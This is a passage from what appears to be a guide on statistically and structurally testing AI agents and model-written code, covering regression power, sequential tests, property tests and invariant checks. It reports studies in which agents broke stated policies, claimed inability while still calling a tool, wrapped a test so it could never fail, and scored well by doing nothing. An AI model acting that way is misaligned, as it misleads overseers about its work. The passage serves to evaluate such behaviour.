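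The office may also want to test each type of invoice separately. With 20 types and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the tests are independent. Holm's correction lowers that chance by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold. Chandrahas applied the correction to published scores for nine language models on a test of about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to rule out chance.

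### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the baseline passes 90% of invoices and the office wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no fall, and wants a 90% chance of detecting the fall if there is one. If the two versions run on separate groups of invoices, the number of runs needed for each is

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

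Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.8 and p̄ is their average, 0.85. The normal curve gives z_α = 1.645 for the 5% false-alarm rate and z_β = 1.282 for the 10% chance of missing the fall. The numerator is (0.831 + 0.641)² ≈ 2.165. Dividing by 0.01 gives 216.5, so the office needs 217 runs per version, each on a different invoice. A slightly simpler formula in *AgentAssay* gives 215.

Small drops take many more runs to detect. With the same error rates, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 750 runs per version, and detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 4,200.

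Running both versions on the same invoices reduces these numbers. If d is the share of invoices on which the two results differ, the approximate number of invoices needed is

n = (z_α + z_β)² (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is now the size of the drop to detect. In the office's example d was 9%, so it would take about 300 invoices to detect a fall from 92% to 87%. With separate groups it would take about 640 for each version.

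Many teams use far fewer runs. Andrew Donheiser's guide for Red Hat, *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), recommends running each test query eight times and requiring a set share of successes, such as 85%. At 85%, the agent needs at least seven successes to pass. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would fail this check about 19% of the time, and one whose rate had fallen to 80% would still pass about half the time. The guide warns of false failures near the threshold and suggests initially setting it 5% to 10% below the target. If the office required only six successes out of eight, the 90% agent would fail only 4% of the time, but the 80% agent would pass 80% of the time. A nightly check like this can catch an agent that has started to call the wrong tool on nearly every request, but it can't reliably detect a 10-point drop on one query.

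### Repeated runs of one case are not new cases

The office could get 200 results by running the agent once on each of 200 invoices or ten times on each of 20. The second option gives much less information about next month's work, because those 20 invoices may happen to be easier or harder than usual. If the agent always gave the same result on the same invoice, the nine extra runs on each would add no information.

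Miller separates the two sources of chance. If the office runs n cases K times each, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V measures how much the probability of passing varies from case to case, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same case. More repetitions reduce only W/K, while more cases reduce both parts. In Miller's example, where every probability of passing from 0 to 1 is equally common, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Four runs per case instead of one then halve the variance, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

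With the same assumptions, 20 invoices run ten times each give a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Treating the 200 results as independent would give about 7 points, half the correct figure. Averaging the runs of each invoice and then calculating the margin of error from the 20 averages avoids this mistake.

Different cases can also be too alike to count as independent. Miller calculated margins of error for a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the margins three times as wide. Invoices from one supplier raise the same problem. The *evalci* library handles it by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related results, so the office could resample each supplier's results as a group.

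Repetition is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for estimating one version's accuracy. The same cases are usually hard for both versions, so pairing the results case by case cancels much of the variation between cases. What remains is mostly variation between runs, which repetition can reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern on most of the benchmarks it examined. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level when single runs are compared without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with averages over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

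If the office cares only about accuracy on a fixed list of invoices, running the agent on that list repeatedly is enough. This is the narrower of the two kinds of accuracy that NIST distinguishes. Bjarnason and colleagues measure this kind and calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

### Stopping early with a sequential test

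If a new version fails its first ten invoices, the office doesn't need another 200 runs to reject it. But the office can't calculate p after every run and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows for these repeated checks.

The test keeps a running total of the evidence for a pass rate of 80% against 90%. Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 and each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. The office stops testing and fails the version if the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, or passes it if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. These limits come from the same error rates as before, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed fall. Five failures in a row are enough to fail the version, and 20 passes in a row are enough to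 pass it. Each failure increases the number of passes needed by about six.

Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for the same example, but the formulas in his paper give about 54 for both.) A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 102, so stopping early roughly halves the number of runs. The figure of 217 isn't a fair comparison because it includes the uncertainty in the baseline's score, whereas Wald's test treats the 90% as known. If the baseline really passes only 87% of invoices, the test will too often fail a new version that is just as good.

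The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two values, so the office should set a maximum number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches that limit. It should also take the invoices in random order, because several difficult invoices in a row from one supplier could otherwise end the test early.

Newer methods let the office stop testing whenever it likes. One version starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 8/9 after each pass. If the agent passes 90% of invoices or more, the expected score never rises, and the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. The office can check the score after every run, raise an alarm only if it reaches 20, and keep the false-alarm rate no higher than 5%. Statisticians call such a score an e-process, and *CELEUS* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating language models.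 *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that related methods can detect a change in a stream of results, which would suit an agent already in use.

### What AgentAssay's savings and trace comparisons show

Bhardwaj estimates that a simple regression check could cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 50 test scenarios, 100 runs of each, and large agents that cost $5 to $15 per run. His own experiments used 7,605 runs with five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code) and cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents a run.

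In those experiments, Wald's test cut the number of runs per check from 100 to 22, a 78% reduction. Every check took 22 runs, the fewest in which a version can pass the test, because the agents passed every run. An agent that passes 90% of the time would need about 54 runs on average, so the reduction would be closer to half.

*AgentAssay* also compares execution traces, the records of the steps an agent took. It turns each trace into 14 numbers that describe features such as the tools used, the number of steps, the length of the answer and the cost of the run. A statistical test then compares the averages for the two versions. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass rates.

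But every pass rate stayed at 100%, and Bhardwaj had not deliberately made any version worse. The pass-rate test had no fall to detect, so its 0% was correct. The 86% shows that the trace comparison is sensitive to changes in how agents work, but not that it detects worse results. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are still to come.

A changed trace may be an improvement. If the new version of the invoice agent stops looking up suppliers whose numbers are printed on the invoice, its traces will be shorter and its records just as accurate. Its traces will also be shorter if it stops checking for duplicate invoices, but the pass rate won't fall until a duplicate arrives. The comparison doesn't distinguish these two changes, but it can prompt a person to read some traces. Sometimes the steps themselves are the problem, as in Red Hat's example of an agent that searches the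 web whenever a user writes "Hello". A rule against unnecessary searches would catch this directly.

Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% when the system analyses traces it has already stored. This can't apply to checking a new version, which has no stored traces. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the new version still has to run, although stored traces can replace new runs of the baseline.

### Snapshot tests

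A regression test measures change from the baseline, so it can't show that either version is correct. In the office's example, both versions got the same 12 invoices wrong, and those errors didn't affect the result of the McNemar test.

This weakness is clearest in snapshot tests, which save a program's current output and fail if a later version produces anything different. Developers don't have to work out the right answer, so they can create hundreds of these tests in minutes. Snapshot tests suit changes that should not change the results, such as making the bill-splitting function faster.

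Suppose, though, that the first version of that function split €100.00 into three shares of €33.33 and lost a cent. A snapshot test would save those shares as the expected output. It would pass while the bug remained and fail when somebody corrected the function to return €33.34, €33.33 and €33.33. The developer would then have to work out whether the correction or the test was wrong.

After a large change, hundreds of snapshots may fail for harmless reasons, and a developer who approves all the new outputs at once may approve a real regression among them. Snapshots of free text are also too strict for agents, because the wording changes from run to run. The office would therefore have to save only the fields of each invoice record.

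### Generated tests that lock in faults

Language models can write regression tests, but they often take the expected result from the code they are shown. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied what happens when that code is wrong. They took 145 pull requests from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and inserted small faults into the new code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could detect. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test after seeing the faulty code and the code from before the pull request, but not the correct new code. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

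| Type of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behavior, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that required this error and would fail once somebody repaired the function.

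The way test generators choose which tests to keep explains part of this result. They normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and otherwise revise or discard it. A test that reveals a fault in that code must fail on it, so this procedure removes the tests that reveal faults. Charoosaei and colleagues counted some fault-revealing tests only because they kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision. They suggest that tools report such failures as possible faults in the code.

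The researchers also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, inserting the same fault into each new version of the code. At the end of the study period, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed with the fault present. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven of 2,480 came to detect the fault. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36% of cases for SciPy, 8% for pandas and 6% for Qiskit.

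These percentages don't estimate how many generated tests are harmful in ordinary use, because every test in the study came from faulty code. The faults were also artificial, and a stronger model might notice more of them. The persistence figures assume that nobody found and fixed the fault in some other way. Still, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 3.5 to 1 in all three projects. Discarding tests that fail on the current code would also still be a problem with a stronger model.

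When a coding agent supplies regression tests for the bill-splitting function, a developer should compare the shares the tests expect with the office's written rule for dividing bills, because running the tests on the current function shows only whether the tests and the function agree.

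## Writing property tests for code that an agent wrote

The office can also turn its written rule for dividing bills into a property test, which generates many bills and checks that each bill's shares add up to its total. Writing a property test takes more thought than listing examples, because the rule must hold for every correct output and fail for most wrong ones.

### From a rule to a test

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the method as follows. Let f be the function under test and X the set of all inputs. The precondition, pre(x), is true if the function is meant to handle the input x. The property P relates an input to its output, and the test checks the claim that

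for every x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Code usually has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a property test samples some of them. One failure on a valid input refutes the claim that the property holds, while a pass only makes that claim more believable.

To keep the example simple, suppose the office splits every bill equally. The function takes a total in cents and a number of departments, n, and returns the shares in whole cents. A test written with Hypothesis, a property-testing library for Python, needs only three lines:

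```python
@given(total=st.integers(min_value=0), n=st.integers(1, 20))
def test_shares_add_up(total, n):
    assert sum(split(total, n)) == total
```

The first line is the generator, which draws the inputs. It also enforces the precondition that the total isn't negative and there are between 1 and 20 departments. The last line is the oracle. Hypothesis tries 100 generated bills by default.

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced this way of testing with a tool for Haskell programs. Programmers write each property as an ordinary function, and the tool runs it on random inputs. They can also define their own input generators and look at the distribution of the test data to see whether a generator produces the kinds of input they intended.

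Suppose the coding agent's function rounds every share down. The test might first fail on a bill of €7,310.57 for 13 departments, where the shares add up to two cents less than the total. That input gives a developer little idea of what went wrong, so Hypothesis shrinks it by trying smaller totals and fewer departments, keeping any change that still makes the test fail, and stopping when it finds nothing simpler. Here it stops at 1 cent and 2 departments, where each half-cent share rounds down to zero and the cent is lost. No smaller input shows the fault, because the test passes on any bill that is for zero cents or a single department.

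### Closing the loopholes

To exclude a function that charges the whole bill to one department, which this test accepts, the office can add the rule that no two shares may differ by more than one cent. That function now fails, and the input shrinks to 2 cents and 2 departments, with shares of 2 and 0. (It would pass with 1 cent, because one of the departments has to pay it.)

A function that returns a single share equal to the whole bill still satisfies both rules, because there are no other shares to compare it with. So the office also needs a rule that the function must return n shares.

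Together, the three rules determine the amounts completely. If the smallest share is m, and k departments pay one cent more than that, where k is less than n, then

total = n × m + k.

So m must be the total divided by n, rounded down, and k must be the remainder. For €100.00 and three departments, m is 3,333 cents and k is 1, which gives €33.34, €33.33 and €33.33. The rules don't determine who pays the extra cent. A function that chose a department at random would pass, so if the office wants the first department on the list to pay, it needs a fourth rule.

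Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, express the same idea with sets. Let S be the set of all correct pairs of input and output, and let Aᵢ be the set of pairs that property i accepts. A valid property accepts every correct pair, so

S ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ⊆ A₁.

A valid property holds for every correct output, so adding one to a test can reject more wrong outputs but never a correct one. For example, if a function is supposed to sort a list, a test that checks only the order would accept code that ignores the list and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a test that checks only whether the items are the same would accept code that reverses the list. A test that checks both properties rejects both functions.

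### Choosing the inputs

The precondition in the office's test leaves out negative totals, which the office would use for credit notes. In Python, rounding down takes −0.5 to −1, so a function that rounds down would split a one-cent credit between two departments by giving each a cent back, and the test would miss the fault. The generator has to produce negative totals if the office will use the function for credit notes, but otherwise a failure on one would be a false alarm.

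Some preconditions link several inputs. For example, if the office splits a bill by percentages, the percentages must add up to 100. A generator that draws three whole percentages from 0 to 100 independently satisfies this about once in 200 tries, so discarding the rest wastes nearly all of the test's work. A better generator draws two cut points between 0 and 100 and uses the sizes of the three pieces, which always add up to 100. Naziri and colleagues found that such constraints usually require a custom generator, because Hypothesis's built-in ones draw each value separately.

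Even with a correct precondition, random inputs may miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of the inputs that the generator draws, N independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If a fault affects 1% of inputs, the chance of missing it is 37% with 100 random draws and 5% with 300. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault, a test needs about 3/p draws, where p is the fraction of inputs affected. For a fault that affects one input in 10,000, that is about 30,000 draws. These figures are only a guide for Hypothesis, which doesn't rely on chance alone. In *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, a talk for the testing company Antithesis, Keefer (2026) says that such libraries also produce duplicate values on purpose and search the code for constants to try.

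A targeted generator can do much better than extra draws. Suppose the function fails only when a bill has fewer cents than there are departments. A generator that draws totals evenly from zero to €100,000 produces such a bill about once in a million draws. If it instead draws half of its totals from that failing range, at least half of the bills trigger the bug, and 100 draws are practically certain to include one. But the developer has to suspect that very small bills are a problem, or read the function's documentation closely enough to notice that they are allowed.

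In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine AI models write property tests. They inserted 365 faults into 40 Python libraries and designed the faults so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them. An agent had to work out from the documentation which inputs to generate. When told to write property tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults.

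Most of the sampled misses happened because the test never checked an input that triggered the fault. In 31% of them, the agent had written the test to discard those inputs as invalid. In another 31%, the generator's range of values was too narrow to include them. Hypothesis's developers report in *A Claude Code command for Hypothesis* that models similarly add needless limits, such as a maximum list length, and that explicit instructions not to do so haven't entirely stopped them.

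The wording of the request also affects how many faults the model finds. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a failing test, it found 39.3% of the faults, because it usually stopped after exposing one. It found 81.2% when they asked for property tests covering the documented behaviour. The office should therefore ask its coding agent to test every documented rule, not just look for a bug.

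### What model-written property tests have found

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 tested 100 popular Python packages. It read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong. Its instructions listed common types of properties. For example, reading back what a program has written should return the original data, and applying some operations twice should give the same result as applying them once.

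One of the faults was in NumPy, a numerical library. Its `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution that contains only positive values. The agent wrote a test that tried many different settings for the function and checked that every result was positive. The test found negative results, caused by a loss of precision in the arithmetic. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues note in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that the agent's proposed repair was wrong. They wrote a different one, which NumPy's maintainers accepted.

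The agent produced 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 28 (56%) described real bugs, though only 16 seemed worth reporting to the maintainers. They drew the 50 at random from the 80% of reports that a model ranked highest, so the rate for all 984 is probably lower. If none of the lowest-ranked fifth described real bugs, the rate would be about 45%, and each real bug would have cost about $12 instead of the $9.93 that Maaz and colleagues calculate. The verdicts are also uncertain, because the two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports.

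Naziri and colleagues used almost the same instructions with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC compiler and cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times. Many of these programs take input written in a particular language, so a generator has to produce valid database queries or small C programs, for example. Writing the tests cost about $2.20 per feature tested.

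The researchers sent 180 bug reports to the maintainers, who had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet decided on 68 by the time of the paper. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had also been reported by other people. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The rest concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a rule for what the result should be. For example, cronie listed a job for midnight on Monday even though the job was set to run every second day from Sunday. The test caught this by comparing cronie's list with times calculated from the manual.

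The studies' success rates differ widely, mainly because people judged the failures at different stages:

| What people judged | Number judged | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Naziri and colleagues: failures of finished tests, before sorting | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Maaz and colleagues: higher-ranked reports, after the agent's own sorting | 50 | 28 (56%) |
| Maaz and colleagues: reports with the top score | 21 | 18 (86%) |
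| Naziri and colleagues: reports that researchers had read and reproduced, and maintainers had decided on | 112 | 109 (97%) |

The 30% is the most relevant figure for an office that plans to read every failure itself, but it comes from only 30 failures, so its 95% interval runs from 17% to 48%. The 97% depends on a lot of screening before any bug was reported. A model first discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and then the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug. Nobody checked the discarded failures, so they may have included real bugs.

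These studies looked for faults in established software, most of it written by people. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran model-written property tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had passed the unit tests of two benchmarks. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed a property. On one of the benchmarks, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden set of tests still failed a property. Some of these failures may be due to a wrong property rather than a wrong program. But in a manual audit, 26% of the property failures revealed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which serve as the golden answers.

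Property tests don't replace example tests, though. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude write both kinds of test for 16 programs with known faults. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the office should keep a few worked examples, such as the three shares of €100.00, beside its general rules.

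A documented rule can also be hard to test because the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but the program's output doesn't show how it read a particular line. One of the agent's tests got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. The test put the line in question after 1,000 settings, so cronie would report an error only if it read that line as another setting. Naziri and colleagues point out that the model needed information beyond the rule itself to write this test.

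### Properties that are too weak

A model may write a property that is true but rules out almost no wrong outputs, such as a check that the function returns a list. The test passes and gives false confidence. Maaz and colleagues describe a test that could not fail at all, because their agent had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. When the agent reviewed its own work, it removed the wrapper, and the test then found a bug.

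Li and colleagues built PROBE, a system that finds weak properties by attacking them. One agent writes a property test. If the real function passes, another agent tries to write a clearly wrong function that also passes, such as the one that charges everything to one department. If it succeeds, the system uses that loophole to write a stronger property. This repeats until the second agent fails or the system reaches a set number of rounds. The idea is that finding one loophole is easier than writing a complete specification.

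Li and colleagues evaluated the tests by running them on mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate fault. Of 695 mutants of 82 functions, Qwen3-80B's tests caught 474 (68.2%) when it was asked directly for property tests and 542 (78.0%) when it worked within PROBE. The gain was 5.0 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.2 for GPT-5. PROBE also gives the model information about related functions, but the attacks seem to contribute most of the improvement. In a separate comparison, removing the attacks lowered scores by 7.5 to 11.6 points, while removing the information about related functions lowered them by 4.2 to 6.8.

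These scores cover only functions for which every system wrote a passing test, so they probably leave out some of the hardest ones. PROBE with Qwen cost nearly three times as much as Qwen alone, and more than a fifth of the mutants still went undetected. For a function as small as the bill splitter, a developer can do the same by hand, spending a few minutes trying to write a wrong function that passes all the rules.

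Stronger properties are more likely to be wrong. Three doctoral students reviewed 20 tests from each of four systems. All 20 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were valid, as were 19 from PROBE, a difference that could easily be chance with so few tests. However, Claude Code's tests caught only 70.8% of the mutants. The two systems without an agent had only 13 and 14 valid tests, so weaker properties were not automatically safer.

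### Properties that nobody promised

PROBE's one invalid test concerned a function in SymPy, a mathematics library. According to the documentation, the function returns "<" if a is less than b, and "=" if they are equal, so the model's test required "<" for x² and x³. But the function compares broad classes of growth, and all positive powers of x belong to the same class, so "=" was correct. The property was wrong even though it was based on the documentation, because the documentation used ordinary words in a specialised sense.

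Maaz and colleagues had told their agent to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code, and it still made mistakes of this kind. It reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function handles different calendar systems, but admitted it was confusing. The agent also assumed from the name and structure of `LookupDict` that it should behave like a standard Python dictionary, although the maintainer had already explained to someone else that it shouldn't.

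Requiring departments with equal percentages to pay equal amounts would be the same mistake in a test of the bill splitter. The rule sounds obvious, but no correct function can obey it when two such departments split one cent. A bookkeeper would notice this quickly, but a model that reads only the code may be unable to determine whether the unequal shares are a bug or intentional. Li and colleagues call this an open problem for all methods that generate properties automatically.

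*PropGen* (2026) tested mobile apps with model-written properties, and an automatic repair step fixed 118 of the 127 that raised false alarms. The repair changed the condition checked afterwards in 64 cases and the precondition in 53, so the model had misunderstood which inputs were valid nearly as often as it had misunderstood what the result should be.

But narrowing a precondition can also hide a real fault. In one of Naziri and colleagues' sessions, the agent reported that a PyTorch function failed when the call named no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls, so anyone who kept only the test would have lost the finding. Naziri and colleagues recommend that these tools record the inputs they exclude. If the office's coding agent excluded credit notes after they made a test fail, a bookkeeper could see that in the record and decide whether credit notes should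 count.

### Returning failures to the coding agent

A failed property also gives the coding agent something specific to fix. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes Property-Generated Solver, a system that uses this feedback. One agent writes a program. Another writes up to five properties and about 20 inputs, runs the tests, and returns a failing input and the property it broke. The first agent then revises the program, for up to five rounds.

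This worked better than the other feedback methods tested. On MBPP, a set of about 500 simple programming problems, one model failed 181 problems when it answered directly. The system repaired 48.1% of them, compared with 29.3% for the best alternative. On another benchmark, with only 11 failed programs, it repaired 7 (63.6%) and the best alternative repaired 5 (45.5%). On LiveCodeBench, which has 880 harder problems, the system solved 74.5% in total, and the best alternative solved 72.5%. A later paper, *PGS*, reports a repair rate 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the strongest debugging methods.

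Short inputs made the feedback more useful. The model solved 74.5% of the LiveCodeBench problems when the system returned the shortest failing input, and 71.5% when it returned the longest. He, Shao and colleagues suggest that a long input makes a model follow many irrelevant steps before it reaches the fault. This is a good reason to give the office's coding agent the shrunk bill of 1 cent and 2 departments rather than the original one of €7,310.57.

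The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and a stronger model may gain less because it makes fewer mistakes. The properties were also often wrong. One model wrote correct checks for 82.4% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems but only 48.9% of the hard ones. The same model solved only 1.1% of the hard problems, which supports the idea that checking is easier than programming. To reduce the effect of wrong checks, the system discarded any that rejected a known correct answer.

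Keefer argues that model-written properties have almost no downside, since the worst outcome is some time lost on a rule that doesn't need to hold. That is reasonable when a person investigates each failure. But if failures go straight back to a coding agent, a false rule can make it change correct code. For example, if a rule required three departments to pay equal shares of €100.00, the agent might charge each of them €33.34, and the office would collect €100.02. If the agent also had to keep the total correct, no function could satisfy both rules, and the agent would use up its remaining rounds trying to find one. A bookkeeper should therefore approve each rule before the coding agent acts on any failures of that rule.

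## Checking an agent's answers and actions against invariants

Property tests suit the bill-splitting function because a computer can run it thousands of times at almost no cost. The invoice agent is slower and more expensive to run, and the office has no agreed answer for most of its records. The office can still check those records against invariants, which are conditions that every correct output or sequence of actions must satisfy. A small program can check most invariants on all 10,000 records each month.

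### Deriving invariants from the task's rules

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, give a useful procedure for deriving such conditions. They studied places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. For each one, an AI agent described what the call had to achieve, but not how the program did it. A second agent listed the ways the call could fail and proposed conditions to prevent each failure. It kept a condition only if the condition would prevent a concrete failure that the agent could name, rejected no legitimate result, and wasn't already implied by the other conditions. The second agent never saw the code, because anyone who reads the existing checks first tends to repeat their omissions.

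The office can apply the same three tests to its rule that it pays each invoice once. The rule is meant to prevent double payments, but the condition "each invoice has exactly one payment" would also reject an invoice that the office has agreed to pay in two instalments, so the condition has to allow for agreed instalments.

Invariants for an agent's work fall into five kinds:

| Kind | Invariant for the accounts office | A wrong result that satisfies it |
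|---|---|---|
| Form | The record has every required field, and the due date is a real date | The delivery date, entered as the due date |
| Internal consistency | Line items plus tax equal the total | A complete set of amounts from another invoice |
| Grounding | The invoice number and any quoted passage appear in the document | The order number, entered as the invoice number |
| Order of actions | A manager approves the invoice before the agent pays it | A payment that the manager approved by mistake |
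| Effect | One invoice creates one payment, or the agreed instalments | One payment to the wrong bank account |

The consistency rule can fail even when the agent has copied the invoice correctly, because suppliers make arithmetic mistakes. The office wouldn't want the agent to change a figure to make the sum work. A better rule is that either the amounts add up or the agent has marked the invoice as inconsistent.

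Grounding in sources matters more for written work. If an agent reports on a supplier's finances, a program can search the cited accounts for every passage in quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing. The search would expose an invented quotation, but it wouldn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim beside it. Figures the agent calculated won't appear in the source, so they need a different check, such as repeating the calculation.

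### Checking what the agent did

Checking the order of actions requires the record of the agent's steps, and the rule has to link the right steps together. "An approval comes before every payment" would accept an approval of some other invoice. The office needs a stricter version:

for every payment p, there is an earlier approval a with invoice(a) = invoice(p) and amount(a) = amount(p).

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, wrote rules of this kind for simulated customer service. One shop's policy required the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. For opening an order, their rule requires an earlier customer lookup that succeeded and returned the order's owner. Without the ownership condition, customers could identify themselves and then see somebody else's order.

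The agents did not always follow a policy given in their instructions. Conformance was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Both rose to 100% when software checked each proposed action and made the model choose again if the action broke a rule. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

The 100% applies only to the rules as written in code. The shop allowed refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the coded condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A separate check has to confirm that the card belongs to the customer.

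A correct final state doesn't show that the agent followed the rules along the way. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 71 of 570 successful training runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, broke a rule. Only 11 of 341 successful runs on a set of airline tasks broke one, because a forbidden change to the database usually made the task fail as well. But a different model broke a rule in 17 of its 98 successful runs on airline tasks.

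Correct-looking steps can also produce a wrong final state. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a benchmark of 555 simulated business tasks, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) describe an agent that processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order. It failed only the check on the final state, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

The agent's reply and its actions need separate checks too. Red Hat's guide warns that an agent may write that it can't do something and still call the tool that does it. Banerjee and colleagues count a required action only if the call succeeded, but count a forbidden action even if the tool refused it. The office could likewise count every attempt to pay without approval, since the agent needs attention even when the bank blocks the payment.

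### What a passed check leaves open

If an invariant is correct, every correct output satisfies it:

correct ⇒ invariant holds.

An output that breaks a correct invariant is wrong, but one that satisfies it is free of only one particular error and may contain others. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a correct invariant is a complete oracle, because it raises no false alarms, but seldom a sound one, because wrong outputs can still pass.

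The number of records that break an invariant is therefore a minimum for the number that are wrong. Suppose 200 of the month's 10,000 records are wrong and 120 of them break an invariant. The office knows that at least 120 records are wrong, but the other 80 are among the 9,880 that passed, and the office cannot tell from the results how many there are.

Some of the 80 may be consistent records assigned to the wrong supplier. If two companies have similar names, the agent can copy every amount correctly, get a manager's approval and make a single payment to the wrong one. Comparing the tax number on the invoice with the one on file for the supplier the agent chose would catch this error, but not a payment to the right supplier's old bank account.

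An agent can satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, so the correct result was an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent.

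Each prohibition therefore needs a matching completion condition. The office could require that by the end of each day, every invoice received is either recorded in the ledger or placed in a clerk's queue with a reason. Banerjee and colleagues found that on tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents did nothing forbidden in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In about 24% of trials, the agent obeyed every prohibition but still failed the task.

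### Metamorphic relations

An invariant can also compare the outputs for two related inputs. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and it can expose an error when neither output looks wrong by itself. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where Rᵢ describes how the inputs are related and Rₒ how the outputs must then be related. For a program that squares numbers, x and −x must give the same result. A program that returned 7 for every number would also satisfy this relation. As *Gimitest* (2026) notes, metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

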